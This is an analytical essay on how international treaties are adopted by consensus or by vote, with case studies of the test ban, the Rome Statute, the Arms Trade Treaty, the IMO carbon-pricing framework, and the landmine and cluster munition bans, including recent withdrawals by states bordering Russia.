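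Stiell has promised to seek outside advice on reform. According to Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy*, he set out five priorities on 3 December, including closer cooperation between successive presidencies, year-round contact with governments and better tracking of promises. These priorities would leave every state's veto in place. The same day, Berwyn (2026) reported in *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* that independent experts were calling for new voting rules.

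After the collapse, Bowen said the obstacle was that changing the consensus rule itself takes consensus. That is true of Rule 42, because the Convention requires the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. In 1996 the parties considered alternatives that included a seven-eighths majority, but nobody changed position. The General Assembly could add political pressure, but it presumably cannot adopt the rules for the parties.

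Johan Rockström, who directs a climate research institute in Potsdam, argues that nothing prevents the conferences from voting today, because they adopted consensus only by habit. Depledge treats consensus as the default when states have not agreed on a voting rule. A president who called a vote on a substantive decision would therefore face an immediate challenge, and the losing states could claim the result was invalid.

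In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed getting around the problem by writing a voting rule into the Convention itself, which the parties can amend by a three-quarters majority. That would take about 148 votes if every party voted. Each government would then have to ratify the amendment, so some parties might accept voting while others did not. A state that refused to ratify could argue that decisions adopted by vote did not apply to it. The proposal never gained enough support, and the parties put it on hold again on the first day at Antalya.

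Reformers would also need to settle how countries would make financial decisions, a dispute that helped prevent the adoption of Rule 42. Any rule that let the EU outvote oil exporters on emissions could also let developing countries outvote the EU on climate finance, unless financial decisions had a separate voting threshold.

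## Treaties adopted by vote after consensus failed

The climate parties have never formally outvoted an objector on a treaty text, but other negotiators have. In 1996 and 2013, a few states blocked finished arms control treaties in forums that worked by consensus, and the UN General Assembly then adopted the texts by vote. In both cases the decision rule changed but the text did not, so they come closer than the statistical studies to isolating the effect of voting. Conferences in Rome in 1998 and New York in 2017 also adopted treaties by vote, against the wishes of some of the most powerful states.

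### The test ban and its 44 required states

The Conference on Disarmament had 61 members in 1996 and could adopt a text only if all of them accepted it. India opposed the draft test-ban treaty, and on 22 August the negotiators gave up, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons. India had no veto in the General Assembly. In a letter also dated 22 August, Australia asked the Assembly to meet from 9 September to act on a test ban, according to the minutes of the UN General Assembly (1996).

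The UN General Assembly adopted the *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) on 10 September, nineteen days after consensus failed in Geneva. In the roll call, 158 members voted in favour. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. Another 19 members did not vote.

India could no longer block the text, but it could still keep the treaty from taking effect. The drafters had listed the 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified it, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. India objected to being listed because it would face constant pressure to ratify a treaty that could not take effect without it.

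The list also gave this power to states that had supported the text. In September 2026, The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counted nine listed states that were not parties. Only one of them had voted against the treaty.

| Listed state | Vote in 1996 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Against | Never signed |
| North Korea | Did not vote | Never signed |
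| Pakistan | In favour | Never signed |
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States | In favour | Signed but never ratified |
| Russia | In favour | Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 |

India's ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force. Some other governments may have found the treaty easier to support because they knew it would not bind them soon.

Tonga's ratification in August 2026 brought the number of parties to 179. If the treaty had required any fifty ratifications, it would have been in force for more than two decades, but it would now bind only two of the nine states with nuclear weapons, Britain and France. The list of states that must ratify protects each of them from giving up tests while its rivals remain free to test. In the formal models, this protection makes most sense if a single outsider can destroy the whole benefit. A test ban does not quite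 fit that condition, because a North Korean test does not cancel what other states gain from American and Russian restraint.

Governments have mostly refrained from testing anyway. North Korea is the only state known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998, though President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. The treaty's on-site inspections could help settle such accusations, but its members cannot order one until the treaty is in force.

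### An unrecorded vote in Rome

Consensus on the statute of the International Criminal Court broke down on the last day of the conference that was writing it. Adriaan Bos, who had chaired the preparatory talks, asked the 160 delegations to adopt the draft by consensus, but two governments still wanted changes, according to the United Nations press release *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998).

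India proposed amendments to limit the Security Council's role and ban the use of nuclear weapons. The United States proposed that the International Criminal Court have jurisdiction over states outside the treaty only with their consent. Norway moved that the Committee of the Whole, in which every delegation had a seat, take no action on these amendments, so delegates voted on whether to consider them instead of on their content. Norway's motions passed by 114 votes to 16 on India's amendments and by 113 to 17 on those of the United States. The committee then approved the draft without a vote. In the final session the United States requested an unrecorded vote, and the conference adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

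Under a consensus rule, the majority would have had to bargain over the American demand or give up the treaty. A concession probably would not have made the United States a party, because 34 senators could still have blocked ratification.

The United States also objected that the International Criminal Court can try a non-party's citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. A government has more reason to fight a treaty from outside if staying out does not fully free it from the treaty's effects. The United States signed the court's statute in 2000, announced in 2002 that it would not ratify it, and has since imposed sanctions on the court's officials. Israel also signed and then said it would not join. China, which told the conference that the statute should have been adopted by consensus, has never signed.

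The vote was unrecorded, so there is no official list of how each state voted. *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court* (Scharf 1998) names the seven opponents as the United States, China, Israel, Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Yemen. None of the seven is a party to the treaty. The naming of Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Yemen is disputed. The press release is a safer source for a count because it summarises what delegates said about their own votes. The United States, China and Israel said they had voted against. Mexico, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Trinidad and Tobago, and Turkey said they had abstained.

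States abstained for different reasons. Mexico disliked the ban on reservations, and Sri Lanka and Turkey wanted the court to cover terrorism. Singapore complained that a small group of countries had written important provisions in the last hours. Trinidad and Tobago, which had helped start the process, would not sign for the time being because the statute left out the death penalty. It ratified in April 1999, less than nine months later, and Mexico followed in 2005.

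### Arms sales after two failed conferences

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess whether weapons they export could be used for serious abuses. In 2009 the United States made consensus a condition of its support for the negotiations, and in July 2012 it blocked agreement. Two lawyers who followed the talks later welcomed the delay, calling the final treaty much stronger than the 2012 draft in the Arms Trade Treaty Legal Blog's *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013). A veto can give a treaty's supporters time to improve the text, though the Arms Trade Treaty's supporters could not have counted on that outcome.

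At the second conference, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Mexico proposed adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no established definition of consensus, and Nigeria, Japan, Costa Rica, Chile and Colombia agreed. Russia called this "a manipulation of consensus", according to *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*. The conference president ruled that there was no consensus. He later told the General Assembly that this was because of the three states' objections, although he had ruled only after Russia spoke.

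Five days after the conference failed, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’* gives the roll call and the objectors' reasons. Iran said the treaty did not ban weapons transfers to foreign occupiers. Syria wanted a ban on arming unauthorised groups, and North Korea did not want exporters judging their customers' human rights records.

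Some abstainers objected to the vote itself. Nicaragua's delegate warned that adopting the treaty by vote would waste a chance at universal membership, and Cuba accused supporters of forcing a decision. Others, including Indonesia and Ecuador, thought the treaty favoured arms exporters over importers. Support was slightly higher than the 154 recorded votes in favour. Angola, recorded as abstaining, and Cape Verde, recorded as absent, said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA (2013).

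The treaty needed fifty ratifications, from any states, to take effect, which it did in December 2014. By August 2026 it had 118 parties, according to the head of its secretariat (Solmirano, 2026, *Status of Participation*). None of the three states that had blocked it had joined.

The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, voted for the treaty and signed it in 2013. In 2019 it said it would not become a party, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The other states had accepted a consensus rule to keep the United States in the negotiation and had put up with its veto in 2012, but it still did not join.

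### A ban without the nuclear powers

The deadlocked Conference on Disarmament had never begun to negotiate a legal ban on nuclear weapons, so by 2016 governments that wanted one had no draft to take elsewhere. In December of that year, the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a separate conference that could decide by vote.

The nuclear-weapon states boycotted the conference, and most of their allies also stayed away. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, they argued that a ban would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty by letting governments choose between the two. The ban's supporters reject this argument, and all parties to the ban also belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

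The conference adopted the ban in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The result mostly reflects who attended, so the 35 votes against holding the conference are a better measure of the opposition.

The treaty entered into force in January 2021. At the end of 2025, 99 states had signed or joined it, just over half of the world's 197 by the count in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). None of them has nuclear weapons, so the treaty places no direct limit on any existing arsenal. Its supporters hope that a broad ban will gradually make the weapons less acceptable.

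### Who joined after losing the vote

The table compares the votes with the treaties' membership in 2026. For the criminal court, it includes only the eight states that said they had voted against the statute or abstained.

| Treaty | Voted against | Now parties | Abstained | Now parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 3 | 1 (Libya) | 5 | 3 (Cuba, Lebanon, Tanzania) |
| International Criminal Court, 1998 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 (Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago) |
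| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 2 (China, Ecuador) |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the 10 votes against came from a state that later joined the treaty, compared with 7 of the 34 abstentions. The states that joined usually took a long time. Libya and Tanzania ratified the test ban in 2004, Lebanon in 2008 and Cuba in 2021. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 and Ecuador in February 2026, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Arms Trade Treaty*. Three other states that abstained on that treaty, Angola, Bahrain and Eswatini (then called Swaziland), have signed but not ratified it.

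The roll call and list of parties for the Arms Trade Treaty show that 109 of the 154 states that voted in favour (71 per cent) are parties. So are 5 of the 13 that were absent, but only 2 of the 26 that voted against or abstained (8 per cent).

Those 26 states disliked the treaty before the vote, and most would probably have stayed out even if the conference had adopted it by consensus, so the gap does not mean that losing a vote kept them out. Nicaragua's warning might apply to a few states that cared about the procedure. Angola, for example, said it had hesitated because such an important treaty should be adopted by consensus, and it has still not ratified. But 45 of the states that voted in favour have not joined either.

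These treaties were adopted only because they were put to a vote. Otherwise, Iran, North Korea and Syria could have blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which now has 118 parties. Voting did much less to bring in major powers. China's accession to the Arms Trade Treaty is the only clear case of a large state joining after it had voted against a treaty or abstained. India has stayed out of the test ban for thirty years. The CTBTO's *Record number of countries back CTBT resolution* reports that India also abstained, with Mauritius and Syria, on a later Assembly resolution urging more states to join.

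Adopting a treaty by vote did not necessarily make it more demanding. The test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty both kept concessions that negotiators had made while seeking consensus, and Ireland said after the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty that it would have preferred the treaty to go further. The Rome Statute is a better example of voting affecting a treaty's content, because the majority could refuse to consider the American amendment.

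### A majority that did not hold

In the arms control cases, opponents had little time between the failure of consensus and the vote to change the result. By contrast, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approves new rules at one meeting and adopts them at a later one. This gave opponents of its carbon-pricing plan six months to try to influence other governments.

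The plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, would limit the emissions a ship's fuel produces per unit of energy from 2028. Ships that exceeded the limits would pay a penalty, set at $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide for missing the weaker of two targets. The money would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the plan by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Saudi Arabia and Russia voted against it, and the United States had walked out of the talks. Supporters had 80 per cent of the votes cast, and formal adoption in October required two-thirds.

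Before the October meeting, President Trump threatened sanctions against countries that voted for the framework, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, so the states never voted on adopting the framework.

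At least 14 of the 63 states that had approved the plan in April therefore did not vote against delaying it. Some may have supported the plan but wanted more time. But if the states that opposed the delay had voted for adoption and those that supported the delay had voted against, the plan would have received only 46 per cent of the vote. The timing suggests that American pressure mattered, but oil exporters were also lobbying, and the votes alone do not show each government's reasons.

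The United States had a stronger reason to press other states over this framework than over an ordinary treaty. The framework would amend an existing convention on pollution from ships, whose parties accept such amendments by default unless they object in time. Governments that apply the convention also enforce it on foreign ships in their ports, so American-owned ships would have faced the charges abroad even if the United States had refused to take part. The surest way to avoid the charges was therefore to stop the framework from being adopted.

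A state that threatens to punish others for their votes also needs to know how they voted. An unrecorded vote, like the one the United States requested in Rome, would make such a threat harder to carry out, but it would not remove the pressure, because delegates usually reveal their governments' positions in debate.

The United States and oil-producing states tried again to weaken the framework at talks in September 2026, but it survived, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). In late November, most of the states that spoke in a working group still supported its basic design, according to a summary by University College London researchers reported in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Support might still have fallen short of two-thirds of the votes, but no vote was held. Ship & Bunker's *No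 Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that the committee, which met in London from 30 November, used the day reserved for the postponed vote to continue its ordinary session.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, did not want another divisive vote, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). He said reaching consensus mattered more than rushing an adoption that failed to bring the sides together, the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *ΙΜΟ* (2026). That article also mentions wars and new worries about energy security since April 2025. These may have weakened support for the plan independently of any American threat.

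The committee turned instead to a compromise by the chair of its greenhouse gas talks. It replaces the two targets with a single one that would later split in two, and it leaves the figures open. Under an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, companies that miss their target could also invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into a fund, and might earn a return on the money they owed.

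Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported on 3 December that the closing session had approved the compromise text as the basis for further talks. Earlier that day, Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) had said the committee still had to approve the outcome on 4 December. Either way, the IMO has not adopted a carbon price. Governments must circulate any substantial change for six months before adopting it, so the rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

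Opponents thus obtained a weaker proposal even though they had lost the first vote. The concessions have not secured an agreement, and even the weaker version may lack the votes to pass. Tonga has warned that delegations may be unable to resolve their remaining differences at the next meeting. Tuvalu's foreign minister has said that island states are willing to pursue the issue in other forums, such as the International Court of Justice.

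## The Ottawa and Oslo routes: treaties made by willing states

When consensus failed on the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, supporters could take a finished text to the General Assembly. In 1996, governments that wanted to ban antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, had no such text. They set up their own negotiation and gave a say only to states that accepted a ban in advance. A decade later, another group did much the same for cluster munitions, bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area.

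### A landmine ban in fourteen months

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, already restricted the use of mines. In May 1996 its members finished revising those rules. Armies could still use antipersonnel mines if the mines were detectable and either destroyed themselves after a time or lay inside marked and guarded areas. Governments could delay some of these requirements for up to nine years. Dozens of states already wanted a complete ban, but several large military powers would not have accepted one.

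That October, Canada hosted a meeting of about fifty governments that supported a ban, with others attending as observers. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to Ottawa to sign a treaty before the end of 1997, although nobody had negotiated one yet. The fixed date discouraged delay, because a government that held back would have to explain its absence from a public ceremony.

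Each government decided for itself whether to take part, by endorsing a declaration issued in Brussels in June 1997 that called for a total ban and the destruction of stockpiles. Governments that did not endorse it could observe the final conference but not vote. Opponents therefore could not withhold a negotiating mandate. The United States had at first preferred to work through the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China were members, but talks there never began. It joined the Ottawa talks in August 1997, a few weeks before the final conference.

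The conference opened in Oslo on 1 September. Under its rules, delegates would seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach it. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, permission to keep antipersonnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, stronger verification and a right to withdraw during a war. It also asked for either a nine-year delay or a condition that the treaty take effect only after a group of states including the five permanent members of the Security Council had joined. Under that condition, Russia or China could have kept the landmine ban from taking effect by not joining, as India can with the test ban.

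Too few delegations supported the package. The chair gave the Americans an extra day to look for a compromise, and on 17 September they gave up. The conference's rules allowed a vote, but it adopted the treaty the next day without one. As at the Rome conference a year later, the majority could refuse American demands that a consensus rule would have forced it to bargain over.

In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Entry into force required forty ratifications, which could come from any states. Members must immediately stop using, producing and transferring antipersonnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten.

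### Cluster munitions and the American alliance

In November 2006 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 49 governments attended and 46 of them endorsed a declaration. They promised that by the end of 2008 they would conclude a treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This aim was vaguer than a total ban on landmines, so a government could endorse it and still hope to exempt its own weapons. Of the three that did not endorse the declaration, Japan later joined the treaty, but Poland and Romania have not.

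The final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, could also decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States did not attend, but its allies worried about the legal risk of fighting alongside it. The draft banned assisting anyone with a prohibited act, and an officer who planned a joint operation with American forces might be accused of giving such assistance.

Article 21 of the treaty met this concern by allowing members' forces to take part in operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. Members must also encourage other states to join and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan had all pressed for such a clause, and all four joined.

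The clause may not have been necessary. The landmine treaty has no equivalent, yet the same four countries joined it, some after declaring that joint operations alone would not count as assistance. But the clause kept allies in the cluster munitions treaty and weakened it only modestly, since it left the ban on members' own weapons intact. The American proposals of 1997 would have weakened the landmine ban itself. The Dublin delegates did make one exception to the cluster munitions ban, for munitions with fewer than ten submunitions that can each detect a single target and that meet other safety conditions.

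According to the aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion, the treaty was ready on 30 May 2008, opened for signature that December and entered into force on 1 August 2010. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

In November 2011 the United States and other states outside the treaty tried to pass weaker rules in the old consensus forum. Their draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones under certain conditions. About fifty states, most of which had signed or joined the Oslo treaty, refused to accept it because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had just banned. Like the EU later at Antalya, they used the veto to protect a higher existing standard. But their veto also left the largest holders of cluster munitions,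 which were not going to join the Oslo treaty, without even a partial ban.

The landmine negotiations produced a weak text, the 1996 protocol on mines, and a strong one, the ban. India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are parties to the protocol but have never joined the ban. Negotiating by consensus did bring these states in, but the obligations they accepted have not kept Russia from laying mines across Ukraine.

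### Who stayed outside, and with how many weapons

Neither ban has an official inspectorate. The campaigns for the two bans run the main public record, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Its researchers rely on government reports, published images and local contacts. They openly favour the treaties, which is a reason to be careful with their explanations of why a state changed its behaviour, but they also publish a lot of evidence unfavourable to their cause.

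The landmine ban had 162 parties in November 2026, including Lebanon, which had recently joined, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report, counts 35 states outside the treaty. The cluster munitions treaty has 112 parties, and 12 more states have signed but not ratified it, according to Mines Action Canada. The table also lists the governments that the Monitor's 2026 editions identify as users, excluding unconfirmed cases. The cluster munition users come from Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026).

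| | Landmine ban | Cluster munitions ban |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| Share of 197 states | 82% | 57% |
| Recent government users | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Users that are parties | Ukraine | None |

China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States, Israel, Iran, Egypt and both Koreas are outside both treaties. Brazil, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine joined the landmine ban but not the ban on cluster munitions.

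The share of landmines outside the treaty is harder to estimate. In 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines thought that non-parties held about 160 million antipersonnel mines, and it now thinks they may hold fewer than 50 million. Much of that fall may be a correction to the figure for China, which the campaign once estimated at 110 million mines. In 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. If the 1999 total included the old Chinese figure, this correction accounts for almost all of the difference.

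Parties had destroyed more than 55 million mines by late 2025 and had 3.6 million left to destroy, nearly all of them Ukraine's. If non-parties hold 50 million, they have about 93 per cent of the remaining stocks, partly because the parties have destroyed so many of their own. The destroyed and remaining mines total about 109 million, of which the parties have destroyed roughly half. That fraction is probably slightly too high, since the total leaves out mines that non-parties have used or scrapped.

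The balance looks less favourable for cluster munitions. According to DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, 42 parties have destroyed their declared stocks, which contained almost 180 million submunitions. The United States alone reported having about 730 million in 2004, roughly four times as many.

Known production is also mostly outside the treaties. The Monitor's 2025 list of landmine producers had 12 states, all non-parties. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. Its 2026 list of cluster munition producers has 18 states, also all non-parties, and there is recent evidence of production in seven: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Both lists include states that merely refuse to rule out production.

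### Whether the bans restrained non-parties

The case that the treaty affected non-parties is strongest for the trade in mines. From 1999 until late 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines never conclusively documented a transfer of antipersonnel mines from one state to another. At least nine non-parties, including China, India, Russia and the United States, had formally suspended exports. The campaign attributes this to the movement against mines and the stigma that the treaty created.

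The dates are better evidence for the movement's influence than for the treaty's. The United States suspended its mine exports in October 1992, the same month six organisations founded the campaign and five years before states signed the treaty. Public pressure could have produced both the export bans and the treaty. Armies also had their own reasons to give up mines. China, Russia, the United States and other non-parties have destroyed some of their stocks while clearing out obsolete ammunition, which they might have done anyway.

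The United States has never joined the treaty, though its policy has moved towards it and then away again. In June 2022 the Biden administration said it would not export antipersonnel mines or, outside the Korean peninsula, help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. In November 2024 it announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. At least 29 countries and the EU expressed concern, but a second delivery followed in December.

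In 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on American mine use. American forces may have dropped Gator mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to researchers' analysis of geolocated images reported in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The Monitor describes them as antivehicle mines, but the standard Gator bomb also carries antipersonnel mines. The United States had tried to exempt this kind of mixed weapon in Oslo.

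Cluster munitions have followed a similar course. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but that Israel has since agreed to produce them for the United States. The two governments signed the three-year contract in September 2025, and in August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026). North Korea appears to have supplied Russia with cluster munitions. If the stigma had made production unacceptable to these governments, that effect did not last through a period of war and rearmament.

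Votes in the General Assembly suggest wide approval of the landmine ban, but voting in favour does not commit a state to joining the treaty. The annual resolution supporting the ban passed by 142 votes to none in 1997, with 18 abstentions, and by 173 to 1 in 2024, with 14 abstentions. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after voting for the resolution several times. Singapore also votes in favour, but maintains that a blanket ban may be counterproductive. Thirteen states, including India, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, abstained year after year, though Russia began voting against the resolution in 2023.

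Egypt and Iran still complain that the treaty's supporters negotiated it outside the United Nations, so using a separate forum can leave a lasting grievance. But the choice of forum probably did not keep these two states out. Both also say that their security needs prevent them from joining, and a treaty negotiated at the UN would have had to allow them some mines to bring them in.

States that belong to only one of the treaties offer a rough test of whether legal obligations matter. Thailand is a party to the landmine ban but not to the cluster munitions treaty. It used cluster munitions during its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia and accused Cambodia, also a party to the landmine ban, of laying new mines, which Cambodia denied. Thailand took the complaint to the UN secretary-general under the landmine treaty's procedure for resolving doubts about compliance. As of its 2026 edition, the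 Monitor had not confirmed mine use by either army.

Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty either, and has used those weapons in its war with Russia. After reports that its forces had used antipersonnel mines around Izium in 2022, the government said it was investigating and insisted it was complying with the landmine ban. Both cases fit the idea that states treat a weapon they have renounced differently from one they have not. They are weak evidence, because the two weapons have different uses and an army might have preferred one anyway, and because Ukraine's caution about mines did not last.

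Human Rights Watch reports that no party to the cluster munitions treaty is known to have used the weapon since 2008. This good record partly reflects who joined. A government that expected to need cluster munitions had a strong reason to stay out, and the negotiators had deliberately designed the process to allow that.

Some of the most affected countries have joined neither treaty. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began reporting in 1999. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the landmine ban.

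### Six neighbours of Russia

No state left either treaty for 25 years after the landmine ban took effect. Lithuania became the first when it left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Five states, including Lithuania, then left the landmine ban.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
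|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the cluster munitions treaty, so Lithuania was the only one of the five that could leave it.

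All five states gave Russia as the reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons their forces could use. Finland's prime minister said two weeks later that his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changing one.

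Their armed forces had not previously thought they needed the mines. Latvia's commander told an interviewer in January 2024 that far more efficient and modern weapons existed. In December 2024, three months before the ministers called for withdrawal, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that his country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish forces said in 2022 that antipersonnel mines were not a critical capability.

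The Polish government argued that Ukraine's experience showed the value of mines. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International replied that nobody had presented data showing that mines stopped Russian troops, according to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*.

The ministers may have cared as much about deterring Russia and reassuring voters as about any particular military use, but Poland's plans are much more than symbolic. The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, with production starting as early as the end of 2026, and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. If Poland reaches its target, it will have the second-largest known stockpile, after Russia's, and its 15 million mines will equal more than a quarter of all the mines that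 parties have destroyed.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the landmine treaty, withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspension under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Ukraine said that when it joined the treaty, it had relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

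The International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls the suspension unlawful. Its strongest argument is that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and prevents withdrawal during a war. The drafters planned for war, so a war can hardly count as an unforeseen change. The campaign also says that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during armed conflict. That seems to overstate the article, which only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. By 2026 the Monitor was reporting that Ukraine produced and used antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones.

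The ban on leaving during a war was meant to keep states bound by the treaty when their armies most want mines. It also gives a state that fears an invasion a reason to leave during peacetime, because it may be too late once war starts. Finland's reasoning fits this pattern. A right to withdraw in wartime, which the United States wanted in 1997, might have kept the five formally in the treaty. But they would then have been free to lay mines as soon as a war began, so civilians might not have been safer.

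In early 2025, eight parties to the landmine ban had a land border with Russia. Five of them have since left, and no other party has. Ukraine claims to have suspended its membership. The remaining two are Belarus, which is Russia's ally, and Norway, which criticised the withdrawals. Early consent has therefore lasted in nearly every member state, but most of those states faced no threat of invasion from a powerful state outside the treaty.

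These six states also became parties later than the earliest members, between 2003 and 2012, before Russia seized Crimea. Some had taken years to decide. All the states that had ratified by March 1999, including Norway, remain in the treaty. Their early commitment may reflect stronger support for the ban, but most of them are also in safer places.

A state with a threatening neighbour may still join or stay in the Ottawa Convention. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict, although neither Israel nor Syria is a party. Norway stayed in despite its border with Russia. Governments weigh such threats differently, and a state may judge that mines endanger its own civilians more than they help its army.

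The five states faced few consequences for leaving the landmine ban. The treaty has no penalty for withdrawal, and although at least 22 parties expressed concern, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines described the public reaction as relatively muted. Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), a paper for that treaty's review conference, acknowledges slower accessions and Lithuania's departure, which it treats as an exercise of national sovereignty. In late 2025 the landmine ban included every EU country and every NATO ally except the United States, but the five, which belong to both organisations, are now outside it.

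### Where willing states were enough

Low military value made it easier for states to renounce both weapons. Few governments expected to lose a war because they lacked antipersonnel mines, and many had other weapons that could serve the same purpose. But that judgement depended on the wars they thought likely, and it changed when they faced different ones. A state that gives up a weapon because it sees little use for it may therefore take it up again. President Zelenskyy, for example, called the American mines essential for stopping Russian assaults.

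Stigma gave governments a reason to join that did not depend on what their enemies did. Campaigners presented mines as a threat to civilians, who made up 84 per cent of the casualties in 2025, rather than as a question of military balance. It is easier to shame a government for a weapon that maims farmers and children long after a war has ended. Stigma also worked without the largest powers' consent, though the American and Israeli reversals suggest that a government outside a treaty can drop its restraint as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

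The treaties also produced benefits that did not depend on every state joining. When a country clears its own fields, its people are safer whether or not China joins. In the terms of the formal models, an outsider shares or forgoes the benefit but usually cannot undo it, so the organisers could let the landmine ban take effect once any forty states had joined, and the cluster munitions ban once any thirty had. An invader is the exception, because it can mine land that a party has cleared.

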